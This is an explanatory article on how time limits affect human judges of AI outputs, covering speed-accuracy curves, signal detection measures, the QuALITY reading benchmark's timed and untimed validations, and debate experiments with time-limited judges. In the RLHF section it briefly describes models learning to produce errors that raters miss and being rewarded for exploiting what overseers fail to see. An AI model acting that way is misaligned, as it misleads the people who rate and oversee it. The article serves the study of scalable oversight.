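# Time limits in experiments on how well people judge AI outputs

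## How a time limit changes what a judge can catch

In experiments on how well people judge AI outputs, a time limit is the longest a person may take to decide whether an answer is correct, or which of several answers is. Some researchers impose a limit because it is an easy way to make the judge weaker than the system being judged. This simulates a future in which AI systems know more and reason better than the people who supervise them. Others want to find out why judges overlook errors, so they compare judges under a limit with judges who may take as long as they like. The work is part of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising capable systems with limited human effort.

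Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether her landlord may raise the rent this year. The system says he may, citing clause 14 of the lease. A judge has 90 seconds to check this answer against the nine-page lease, and she accepts it. The answer is wrong because clause 14 permits increases only after the "initial term", which page 8 defines as 24 months, and page 1 shows that the lease began 14 months ago. A miss is a judgment that accepts an error as correct or picks a wrong option from a list. This miss could have happened in four ways.

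The judge may have been on page 5 when the 90 seconds ran out, in which case the time limit kept her from reading the definition on page 8. A log of her screen would show that she read until the last second and never opened that page.

The judge may instead have been inattentive. She had page 8 in front of her, or had time to open it, but she skipped the definition or looked at it without taking it in. She could have understood it, but if the observer asks her afterwards how long the initial term is, she can't say.

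In a case of shallow reasoning, the judge read that the initial term is 24 months and read the start date, but stopped before putting the two together. If asked directly whether the initial term is over, she can quickly work it out.

A knowledge gap would arise if page 8 of the lease defined the initial term only as "the statutory minimum" and the judge did not know what the statute says. She could take as long as she liked to read all nine pages, answer every question about their contents and still be unable to tell whether the system is right. The observer could confirm that missing knowledge was the problem by giving her the number and seeing her change her verdict.

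A real miss can have more than one cause. Nine pages hold perhaps 3,600 words, which take nearly fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a judge with 90 seconds has to search the lease instead of reading it all. If she searches in the wrong place, the miss is due partly to the limit and partly to her choice of where to look. The same is true in the reading test QuALITY, where readers get 45 seconds with a text of about 5,000 tokens. Still, the four causes respond differently to extra time. More time will prevent misses caused by unread material. It may prevent those caused by inattention or shallow reasoning, if the judge uses it to look again or think further. It won't help a judge who doesn't know the statute, unless the rules let her look it up. A miss that disappears when the limit is removed is therefore evidence against a knowledge gap, but telling the other causes apart requires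 a further test, such as pointing the judge to the decisive passage.

### The speed-accuracy curve

Psychologists have studied how time affects judgment for more than a century, mostly with much simpler tasks than judging AI outputs. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of this literature, describes a 1911 experiment in which Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. The dominant explanation today is that a person gathers evidence gradually and answers once the total passes some threshold. Gathering evidence for longer averages out the noise, but a person in a hurry lowers the threshold and answers with less evidence.

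Plotting accuracy against time gives the speed-accuracy curve. Its usual equation, which Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, take from a 1977 paper by Wickelgren, is

d'(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and d'(t) = 0 before then.

Here t is the time, and d' (read "d-prime") measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. If each answer leaves her with an impression of how right it looks, d' is the distance between her average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. When d' is zero, she cannot tell them apart. The intercept δ is the moment at which she first does better than chance, and the rate β governs how fast she improves after that. The asymptote λ is the level at which the curve flattens out. Franck and Wagers (2020) explain in *Hierarchical structure and memory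 mechanisms in agreement attraction* that additional time no longer improves performance there.

In a made-up example, δ is 20 seconds, β is 0.02 per second and λ is 3. After 45 seconds the judge has had 25 useful seconds, so d' = 3(1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 1.18. After 300 seconds it is 3(1 − e^(−5.6)), or about 2.99. If the judge has no leaning toward "correct" or "wrong", her accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 72% at 45 seconds and 93% at 300. After the first 20 seconds, the gap between d' and its ceiling λ halves roughly every 35 seconds, so the earlier useful seconds raise d' much more than the later ones.

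With λ = 0, the pure knowledge gap, d' is zero and the judge's accuracy stays at 50% however much time she has. An answer that argues well for the wrong conclusion could push her accuracy below 50%, but this form of the equation cannot represent that. The table adds two intermediate cases. In one, the judge has the knowledge but works at a quarter of the speed. In the other, she works at full speed but knows only part of what she needs.

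| Time | Able and quick (λ = 3, β = 0.02) | Able but slow (λ = 3, β = 0.005) | Partial knowledge (λ = 1, β = 0.02) | Knowledge gap (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45 s | 72% | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| 90 s | 87% | 67% | 65% | 50% |
| 300 s | 93% | 87% | 69% | 50% |
| 600 s | 93% | 92% | 69% | 50% |

The slow judge and the judge with partial knowledge are indistinguishable at 45 and 90 seconds, but 18 points apart at five minutes. An experiment with a single time limit cannot show whether a judge is slow or lacks knowledge, and one with two limits can do so only if the longer limit is long enough.

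Heitz describes a laboratory experiment with the same logic. He and Engle tested whether people with low working memory capacity take in visual evidence more slowly than others, or do worse however long they look. Participants named the central letter in a row of letters, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. As the deadlines lengthened, accuracy in both groups rose from near chance and levelled off at the same point, but it rose more slowly in the low-capacity group. This pointed to slower processing. Average scores at a single deadline would not have shown the difference in rate.

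A low asymptote does not always mean missing knowledge, though, because an asymptote depends on the working conditions as well as on the judge and the task. In sentence-reading experiments of this type, Franck and Wagers note, the words appear one at a time and the reader then judges whether the sentence is acceptable. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* reports asymptotes of 3.58 when the subject stood next to its verb, 2.55 with one clause between them and 1.45 with two. The grammatical rule was the same throughout, so the asymptote presumably fell because readers had trouble remembering a subject they had seen several words earlier and could not go back to. It might well rise if they could reread the sentence.

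It is uncertain how far the equation carries over from flashed letters to leases. Wickelgren offered it only as an example and wrote that "no one knows the correct mathematical form", a line quoted by Ivanoff and colleagues. They add that real accuracy sometimes rises gradually from chance at the start, whereas the equation has it rise abruptly. A single judge reading a long lease probably does not improve smoothly, because she is guessing until she finds page 8 and then she knows the answer. If different judges find it at different moments, the group average still rises smoothly. An average of 72% may therefore mean that every judge is moderately good, or that 44% of them have found the passage and the rest are guessing.

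In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists argued over whether hurried people decide on partial evidence. Ollman had proposed that they only mix pure guesses with fully considered decisions. Heitz recounts that Swensson tested people on a difficult shape-comparison task and set aside the trials that looked like guesses. Accuracy on the remaining trials still varied with time, so people do decide on partial evidence, at least when comparing rectangles. But when a judge's evidence is in one sentence on page 8, the judge's answers could still be a mix of guesses and fully considered decisions.

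### Ways of controlling a judge's time

Experimenters have three main ways to make people answer sooner, and each does something different to the judge.

Studies of judgment on long or realistic material most often use a fixed deadline, which the judge knows in advance. She can plan for it by skipping the introduction, searching for a keyword, or settling for a lower standard of proof. Heitz advises experimenters to first measure how long people take without a limit and then choose deadlines that span that range, because very short deadlines produce guessing and very long ones have no effect. Three deadlines are enough to fit a curve, and five to eight are not unusual. The order of the deadlines should vary between participants, since otherwise the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of time.

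A response signal is a tone or other cue that tells the judge to answer at once, and she doesn't know in advance when it will come. In the usual laboratory form, as Ivanoff and colleagues describe it, she then has 300 milliseconds or less to answer. Because she can't foresee the signal, she approaches every item in the same way, and an early signal makes her answer with whatever she has gathered so far. This makes the method a cleaner measure of what a person knows after t seconds, but also a more artificial one, because someone who has already decided has to wait for a late signal. Heitz cites a comparison by Dambacher and Hübner in which the same people did the same task with both methods. The curves agreed surprisingly well, although accuracy was somewhat lower overall with the signal.

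Instructions and incentives change how a judge weighs speed against accuracy without imposing a time limit. An experimenter can ask people to hurry, but they interpret the request differently and drift back toward their natural pace, and Heitz doubts that anyone can maintain more than three distinct levels of haste. Payoffs are more exact. Fitts gave a point for an answer that was right and fast and deducted one for an answer that was wrong and slow. To encourage speed, he deducted half a point for a correct but late answer and only a tenth for a quick mistake. To encourage accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. Companies create a similar incentive outside the laboratory when they pay raters by the item.

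A time limit may not change how long people take. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), students decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds allowed per pair. They took about as long when allowed 6 seconds as when allowed 8 or 10. People may also be unable to keep to a very short limit. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, 6 of 20 participants could not keep to an average of one second over the whole experiment. A study of judges should therefore report both the time allowed and the time spent.

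To learn how time affects accuracy, an experiment has to set the time limit rather than just record how long judges choose to take, because harder items take longer. Suppose judges spend 40 seconds on easy answers and get 90% of them right, and spend two minutes on hard ones and get 60% right. In the pooled data, more time appears to reduce accuracy, yet an extra minute might have helped with both kinds of answer. People also choose how careful to be. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, since each person chooses their own trade-off between the two.

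A simulation by Heitz shows that comparing accuracy across deadlines can give a very different result from comparing fast and slow answers within one deadline. He set accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90% for three increasingly long deadlines, so more time helped by construction. Within each deadline, however, slower answers were more accurate, less accurate or no different, depending on whether he made errors faster or slower than correct answers. In *Speed accuracy tradeoff?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2020) looked at settings where nobody manipulated time pressure and found that small changes in speed had no consistent relation to accuracy.

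### Telling errors apart and being willing to approve

Even a properly imposed deadline can make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It can also change how readily she says "correct" when she is unsure. Either effect will change how many errors she misses.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use for decisions under noise, separates the two effects by counting two rates. Let H be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Let F be the share of wrong answers that she accepts, which is the false positive rate. Convert each into a position on the normal curve with z, the inverse of Φ. Then

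d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Discrimination is the same d' as in the speed-accuracy curve. The criterion is zero for a judge with no bias and negative for one biased toward approval.

Suppose judges with no time limit accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that their sensitivity (d') is 1.68 and their bias (c) is 0. Under a deadline, they accept 34% of wrong answers. If their acceptance of correct answers has fallen to 66%, d' has dropped to 0.82 and c is still 0, so they have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If it has instead risen to 90%, d' is nearly unchanged and c is about −0.43, so they can tell the answers apart as well as before but have become more willing to accept both kinds. More time is the natural remedy for the loss of sensitivity, while a penalty for approving errors might correct the leniency just as well and cost less.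 An experiment that shows judges only wrong answers cannot distinguish the two cases, because it does not measure how often they accept correct ones.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) applied this analysis to news headlines. They had 760 American participants each judge 16 true and 16 false headlines, about half of the participants with a six-second limit and the rest without one. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Estimated discrimination was clearly lower with the limit, by 0.26. Both groups leaned toward calling headlines false, and the limit did not detectably change this. The small effect on accuracy is unsurprising because the pressure was mild: people in a pilot study without a limit took a median of 6.9 seconds.

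The face-matching results are harder to interpret. In the first experiment, discrimination was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10. Bias did not differ significantly across the five limits when compared directly, which is the relevant test of whether time pressure affects it, although the students leaned toward "match", the equivalent of approval, at every limit except 10 seconds. Fysh and Bindemann also cite an earlier study in which time pressure did increase this bias. Sultan and colleagues call the evidence across other domains mixed, which seems fair.

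In the face-matching experiment, the length of the session influenced approval much more than the time limits did. From the first block of trials to the last, the share of impostors the students caught fell from 74% to 53%, while their accuracy on genuine matches rose from 66% to 81%. Half the students went from long limits to short and half from short to long, so the limits cannot explain this shift toward approval. If everyone had started with the long limits, the shift would have looked like an effect of time pressure.

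Comparing studies raises another difficulty, because they offer judges different numbers of options. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time; with four answers she is right a quarter of the time. The usual chance correction for k options is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1. An accuracy of 70% with two options and an accuracy of 55% with four both come to 0.40. A negative value means that the wrong options attracted the judge more than guessing would have.

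The correction assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, but a judge who can rule out two of four options does neither. The correction also does not make all two-option tasks comparable. Accepting or rejecting a single answer is harder than choosing between a correct and a wrong answer side by side, because the second answer gives the judge more information. On the standard assumptions, accuracy in the side-by-side task is Φ(d'/√2), so the judge with a d' of 1.18 would score 80% there and 72% on single answers. The correction does not remove this difference, because both tasks have a chance level of 50%.

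### Mistakes that time could fix and mistakes that it could not

Which errors extra time would fix matters in practice for training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The first model therefore also learns to produce the errors that raters miss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's weaknesses into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF.

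Casper and colleagues class simple mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable. Raters lose interest, get tired and work under time pressure, and those paid a fixed sum per example have a reason to cut corners. Better working conditions and quality checks would help. Casper and colleagues add that a rater who has all the information but lacks the time or care to use it is in effect a rater who sees only part of it. A judge who runs out of time before finishing a document is one example.

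They class people's failure to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental problem, one that can persist "even given perfect information and extended time". Human intelligence is limited, they argue, so we cannot expect people to grade systems whose abilities exceed their own. They also consider it fundamental that people can be misled. Training a model for human approval rewards it for exploiting whatever its raters fail to see.

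Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft, and they call the item on time, attention and care a marginal case because no one can eliminate human mistakes altogether. The categories of a miss don't fit the distinction neatly either. Unread material and inattention are tractable, but a knowledge gap may be either. If the judge doesn't know the tenancy statute, the developer can hire a housing lawyer and carry on with RLHF as before; the gap becomes fundamental only when there is no such person to hire. Shallow reasoning is also hard to classify. Casper and colleagues include among the fundamental problems errors that raters could find in principle with extensive research and effort, though not in practice. Raters miss these errors for lack of time, and the errors count as fundamental only because finding them would take more time than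 anyone would pay for.

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people who checked a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The study has been cited as evidence that judges would miss some errors even without a time limit. But people with unlimited time may not use much of it. The students who had 10 seconds for a pair of faces answered about as fast as when they had 6, and a rater with no limit may likewise stop as soon as a summary looks fine. Unless the experimenters know how long the raters worked and what they looked at, inattention could still explain the misses. A non-expert's wrong answer to an expert-level question after half an hour of searching is a better candidate for an error that more time would not have prevented.

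## QuALITY readers with 45 seconds and with unlimited time

Many experiments with time-limited judges take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test of whether language models can understand long texts. *QuALITY* used human readers to find questions that a model could not answer by looking up a few matching words. A question counted as hard if most readers got it wrong with 45 seconds to look at the text but right when they could read all of it. The readers acted as judges in that they chose one of four answers, though they were not checking an AI system's output. Other researchers later reused the questions to study AI debate, non-experts who supervise a model, and models trained on human approval.

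### How the two validations worked

The test uses 381 English texts, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, along with articles from *Slate* and some other non-fiction. They average 5,159 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), or roughly 3,900 words. For each text, two freelance writers each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Half of the 22 writers had taught English or literature. Writers had a financial reason to write questions that readers couldn't answer with a quick search, because they earned an extra $1.20 for a question if most timed readers missed it, most untimed readers agreed with the writer's answer, and most untimed readers found the question clear.

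The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Pang and colleagues gave 148 workers a reading comprehension test and invited the 45 who passed to do both the timed and untimed tasks.

In the timed task, a reader first sees the question and its four options without the text, and can study them for as long as she likes. When she clicks a button, the text appears and a 45-second countdown begins. She can skim the text or search it for keywords for 40 seconds. Then it disappears and she has 5 seconds to choose, although she may answer earlier. A blank counts as a wrong answer. The next question is about a different text, and a full task has ten questions. Five readers answered each question. They reported that ten questions took 11 to 12 minutes. Ten full countdowns take only seven and a half minutes, so the readers probably spent at least 20 seconds per question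 before opening the text.

In the untimed task, a reader receives one text and all 20 questions about it, and is told to read the text carefully before answering. After each answer, she also reports whether the question has a single best answer, how much of the text is needed to answer it, and which wrong option is most tempting. Readers estimated that the whole task took 50 to 60 minutes. Three readers completed it for each text in the training set, and five for each text in the development and test sets.

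The writers produced 7,620 questions. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 on which most untimed readers agreed about the answer and most considered the question clear. A question belongs to the HARD subset if at most two of its five timed readers got it right. This subset has 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of those kept.

Timed readers chose the correct answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. To measure untimed accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to three readers each who had not worked on those texts before, and took the majority vote. The vote was correct on 93.5% of these questions (89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the rest).

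The 48.2% is the accuracy of single timed readers, while the 93.5% is the accuracy of a majority vote of three untimed readers, which cancels some individual mistakes. If three readers made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 80% of the time for the majority to be right on 89% of the HARD subset. Readers of the same question tend to make the same mistakes, so a single untimed reader probably scores between 80% and 89% on that subset. Across all the questions, individual readers in the original untimed task agreed with the correct answer 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped to decide which answer was correct. On any of these figures, untimed readers score roughly 35 to 45 percentage points higher than timed readers.

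### A HARD question and an easy one

Here are two questions from the dataset, slightly reworded, with the correct answers in bold.

| | HARD | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the volplas have a limited vocabulary when the narrator took some of them to the valley? | What does Russell fear most? |
| Option a | They were too young to have learned enough English | Disappointment |
| Option b | **They were meeting things they had not known in the laboratory** | Losing his mind |
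| Option c | They were not intelligent enough for a full language | **Being lost and alone** |
| Option d | They were mixing up their own language and English | Living forever |

The HARD question is about Guin's story *Volpla* (1956). The narrator breeds small gliding creatures, teaches them a language he has invented, and drives three of them to a valley on his ranch. Searching the published story for "valley" leads to this scene. The narrator matches the creatures' words for "tree", "rock" and "sky" to the objects, and they have a little trouble with "sky". The scene doesn't explain why. Someone who has read the preceding pages knows that the creatures had lived indoors and learned these words without seeing the things they stood for. The same pages show that the creatures had mastered 800 words without difficulty, which counts against option c, and that the narrator had not taught them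 English, which counts against a and d. A reader with 40 seconds can find the scene but doesn't have time to read the pages before it.

The easy question appears to be about Walton's *To Each His Star* (1952), in which four men drift through space after a shipwreck. A search for "fear" leads to the line that Russell would have left the others long ago "but for that fear". Just before it, he imagines going on alone and losing his mind from loneliness. The reader still has to choose between options b and c, but everything she needs is within a few lines.

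A reader may get the HARD question wrong even if she finds the relevant passage. Suppose she finds the valley scene within 10 seconds and has 30 seconds left to think. She might guess from "tree", "rock" and "sky" that the creatures had never been outdoors, and choose b. If she chooses a instead, her reasoning may have been shallow. The dataset records only which option she chose, so nobody can tell whether she found the scene.

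### Why extra time recovers the misses

At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 170 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of an average QuALITY text. Someone who skims four times as fast still covers about a sixth of it. When untimed readers correctly answer a question that timed readers get wrong, the simplest explanation is that they have read a part of the text that the timed readers didn't reach.

The success of readers with unlimited time is therefore no evidence that the timed readers were inattentive or reasoned too little. It would be better evidence if the texts were short. Almost all of the timed readers could have read an 80-word paragraph in 45 seconds, so if they answered a question about it wrongly and then corrected their answer when given another five minutes, that would suggest inattention or shallow reasoning.

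Pang and colleagues checked whether the timed readers were trying. One question in every ten was a catch question, which the researchers wrote themselves so that a reader could answer it within 45 seconds. Some could be answered with a single search, such as who had spoken a particular line. Readers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, so a general lack of effort cannot explain why they got only 48.2% of the ordinary questions right. The check is imperfect because other catch questions had three clearly improbable options, so a reader could answer them without opening the text. It also cannot rule out lapses of attention on particular questions.

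Timed accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, under the same 45-second limit. Pang and colleagues think the readers had probably developed better ways of searching. The questions also changed between rounds as some writers left and new ones joined, so the size of the practice effect is uncertain. But if better searching explains even half of the increase, some early errors happened because readers looked in the wrong place, and more skill could have prevented them without extra time.

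If unread material causes the misses, HARD questions should require more reading than easy ones. The untimed readers estimated that 81.3% of the HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of the text, compared with 73.9% of the easy ones. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to distinguish the subsets. Each subset is about half of the dataset, so learning that a question needs at least a long paragraph raises the chance that it is HARD from 50% to only 52%. The estimates are also unreliable, with a median agreement between readers of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

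Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the time limit caused wrong answers in more than one way. For 26.1% of the HARD questions, a reader had to read at least a third of the text, which would take about five minutes, so nobody could do it in 40 seconds. For another 55%, she needed a long paragraph or two, which she might have had time to read if she had known where to look, but she could not find the right paragraph without reading the others. For the remaining 19%, a sentence or two would have been enough. Some of those sentences were probably hard to find by keyword, but inattention and shallow reasoning are most plausible as causes of wrong answers here, since a reader who found the sentence had time to finish it.

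If shallow reasoning were the main cause, HARD questions should also require more interpretation than easy ones. Pang and colleagues classified a sample of 500 questions by hand and found that 30% of the HARD ones and 25% of the easy ones required the reader to interpret something the text did not state. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. But the researchers classified the questions without reading the full texts, so they may have missed differences in how much reasoning the questions required.

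DeBERTaV3-large, the best language model of the time, answered 43.3% of the test questions correctly when it received only the question and the options, without the text. People scored 48.2%, not much higher, with 45 seconds to search the text. The model scored 38.2% on the HARD questions, which implies about 48% on the easy ones. It had no text to search, so this 10-point difference cannot come from how hard the answers were to find. The difference suggests that the correct answers to HARD questions often look less likely than the alternatives. A timed reader who finds nothing useful has to go by what sounds plausible, which will often mislead her on these questions.

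### What the untimed condition cannot show

The untimed readers scored well partly because they helped decide which answers were correct. The official answer to each question is the one that its writer and the untimed readers, counted together, chose most often. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of its untimed readers chose that answer and more than half found the question clear.

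A story's plot might depend on a legal term that the writer knows but most readers do not. If four of five untimed readers choose the same wrong option, it becomes the official answer, and the dataset records the one reader who understood the term as having made a mistake. If the five split their votes so that no option has a majority, the question is dropped. Either way, the dataset does not show that most people missed the question despite having unlimited time. The untimed vote disagreed with the writer on 274 of the 7,620 questions, or about 4%. Many of these were probably the writer's errors, but some may have been questions that most readers got wrong.

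Other rules had a similar effect. Writers could skip a text if it was very technical or relied on cultural knowledge they lacked, which kept out some of the material where knowledge gaps are likely. When an untimed reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, Pang and colleagues had the questions answered again to replace hers. They also discarded a reader's whole round of answers if her accuracy in that round was below 75%. These checks make sense for a dataset that needs reliable labels, because such a reader may have misunderstood the story or made little effort, but they also remove many of the people who miss things even with plenty of time.

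The 367 questions that went to new readers are a better measure because these readers had no say in the official answers, but the questions had already passed the filter. The 89.1% on HARD questions is therefore the accuracy of careful readers, voting in groups of three, on questions that earlier careful readers had agreed about. It doesn't show how accurate judges with unlimited time are in general, and it is weak evidence of how common knowledge gaps are outside the dataset.

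The two tasks also differed in ways other than time. All the readers had passed the same qualifying test, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain much of the gap. But timed readers saw each question before the text and moved to a new text each time, while untimed readers could use one reading, and any hints in the other questions, to answer all 20. Timed readers earned a bonus of 20 cents for a correct answer. Untimed readers usually earned 50 cents if both their answer and their opinion of the question's clarity matched the majority's, which rewarded them for choosing what others would choose. Hourly pay was similar, at about $17 for timed readers and $16 for untimed readers. Pang and colleagues removed timed readers who fell below 50% on the catch questions and untimed readers who fell below 75% on the ordinary ones.

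Most of these differences probably widened the gap, although seeing the question first should have helped the timed readers. They are unlikely to account for most of a gap of around 40 points, since only one group had time to read the text. For estimating how much time a judge needs, a more serious weakness is that the study has only two conditions, too few to fit a speed-accuracy curve. Readers may have needed most of the hour, or they may have reached nearly the same accuracy after ten minutes.

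### Questions that are HARD by bad luck

Five readers are a small sample, so some questions enter the HARD subset by chance. Let p be the share of timed readers who would get a question right if a very large number of them tried it. If the five readers answer independently, the probability that at most two of them are right is

P(HARD) = (1 − p)^5 + 5p(1 − p)^4 + 10p^2(1 − p)^3.

| Timed readers who would get it right (p) | Chance that the question is classed as HARD |
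|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 90% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 6% |

A question that 70% of timed readers can answer is therefore classed as HARD about one time in six. A question on which everyone guesses at random has a 10% chance of being classed as easy.

This leads to regression to the mean. When researchers select items because of an extreme result, the next result is usually less extreme, even if nothing else has changed. Suppose that half of all questions have a p of 30% and the other half a p of 70%. Half of the questions will then be classed as HARD, much as in the real dataset. The five original readers will have been right only 25% of the time on the HARD questions, because those were selected for their poor results. Five new readers with the same 45 seconds would be right 37% of the time. An experimenter who gave the new readers two minutes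 and compared them with the original five would attribute to the extra time a 12-point improvement that would have appeared without it.

Whether a question is classed as HARD also depends on when the readers saw it. A question has a 69% chance of being classed as HARD at the first round's average accuracy of 39.5%, but a 35% chance at the last round's average of 58.4%. Some questions may be in the HARD subset mainly because readers saw them before learning to search.

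Luck explains only part of the difference between the subsets, because new untimed readers and the model that never saw the texts also did worse on the HARD questions. The conclusion that people do far better when they can read everything still holds, since the overall timed accuracy of 48.2% comes from questions that were not selected by their timed results. Luck mainly affects experiments that use only HARD questions and take the original readers as their baseline.

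Researchers can correct for this by giving the selected questions to a second group of timed readers and using that group's accuracy as the baseline. They can also do a rougher check without new readers, because Pang and colleagues published the individual answers for all but the test questions. For this check, they can select the questions that at least three of four readers missed, then measure how often the fifth reader got them right.

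## Debate experiments with judges limited to one to five minutes

In a debate experiment, two sides argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to defend, so that a judge who could not work out the answer alone could still recognise it after hearing both sides. The QuALITY questions suit a test of this idea because people who have read the story can usually answer them, while people who have only skimmed it often cannot. A judge with time to read the whole story doesn't need debaters, so researchers first limited the judge's time and later hid the story from the judge.

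### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read QuALITY texts and argue for one of two answers, the correct one or a tempting wrong one. Each side argued once and never replied to the other. An argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the text, each up to 250 characters. Writers did not know whether their answer was correct. For each judge who chose their answer, they earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

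The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. Each judge could study the question and the two answers for as long as she liked before starting a 90-second countdown, when the full story appeared. In one condition she had only the story. In another she also had the snippets for both answers, and clicking a snippet took her to its place in the story. In the third she had the story, the snippets and the arguments. When the time ran out, all of this disappeared and she had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

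Judges were most accurate with the story and snippets, and least accurate with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not help. An appendix reports accuracy separately for each way the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It was an option that at least three of QuALITY's five timed readers had chosen, one that most untimed readers had named as the most tempting, or one that met both criteria.

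| The wrong answer had tempted | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points under the same 90-second limit, so judges who had only the story probably made some of their errors because they had not found the right part of the text. For judges with snippets, someone who knew the story had already found it. Snippets were still weaker help than pointing a judge to the decisive passage, because half of them supported the wrong answer. More than a quarter of judgments made with snippets were wrong. Those judges may have trusted a misleading quotation, failed to draw an inference from a good one, or needed a part of the story that nobody had quoted.

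Most judges finished early, so a lack of time to read the arguments probably doesn't explain why they failed. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Two arguments with an average of 2.4 snippets each can come to 2,200 characters, or nearly 400 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about a minute and a half and leave no time to check anything in the story. The arguments added up to 40 seconds of reading but only 3 seconds to the median time, so many judges must have skimmed them, skipped them, or read less of something else.

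In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, whereas those who reported reading the snippets did better. Each additional snippet supporting an answer made judges about 4 points more likely to choose it when they also had the arguments. Longer arguments had a similar but smaller effect. Correct arguments were no longer than wrong ones on average, so length did not help judges identify the right answer.

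The payment scheme gave judges little reason to use all their time. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. As long as more questions are available, a judge who takes a minute per question and gets 65% right earns $24.60 an hour, while one who takes 90 seconds and gets every question right earns $22. To require some effort, Parrish and colleagues mixed in easy catch questions and excluded anyone who got fewer than 60% of them right. The median judge got 88.9% of them right, which makes general carelessness unlikely.

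### A pilot with 60, 90 and 120 seconds

Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit in a pilot, in which a smaller group of judges tested the arguments while the writers were still working. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges complained that this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit for half of the questions in each of the next two rounds.

| Round | Limit for half of the questions | Limit for the other half |
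|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 60 s |
| 2 | 60 s | 90 s |
| 3 | 90 s | 120 s |

Accuracy increased only very slightly when the limit rose from 60 to 90 seconds. The researchers write that the limit made "virtually no difference" over the whole range, and judges were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. They also report that longer limits helped most when judges had the story alone. These statements are compatible if a modest gain in that condition disappears in the average over all three conditions.

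No round included both 60 and 120 seconds, so comparing those two limits also means comparing different rounds. By the third round the judges had more practice, which added about 4 points over the course of the main study. The group had also changed slightly, since 55 judges took part in the pilot but only 42 completed all three rounds. The writers had received feedback on which arguments worked, so the false ones may have become more persuasive. Practice would exaggerate the benefit of longer limits, and more persuasive false arguments would hide some of it. When judges saw only the story, the writers' arguments could have no effect, so practice might account for part of the gain. Comparisons within a round are more reliable, provided that the two halves contained equally hard questions.

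The expected gain in accuracy from a longer time limit depends on how fast judges read. Suppose the decisive sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in a 3,900-word story, and judges answer correctly if they reach it and guess if they don't. A judge reading 250 words a minute would cover 6% of the story in 60 seconds and 13% in 120, so her expected accuracy would rise from 53% to 56%, which would be easy to miss in a small pilot. For a judge skimming at 1,000 words a minute, it would rise from 63% to 76%. If judges had worked through the story at that speed until time ran out, the improvement should have been obvious. More likely, they searched for a few keywords, read around the hits, and then answered.

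The times from the main study may explain why judges with the story alone gained the most. In that condition, more than half of the answers took over 60 seconds, so a 60-second limit would have cut many of them short. With snippets, more than half took less than 60 seconds, and raising a limit from 90 to 120 seconds can do little for judges who answer that quickly.

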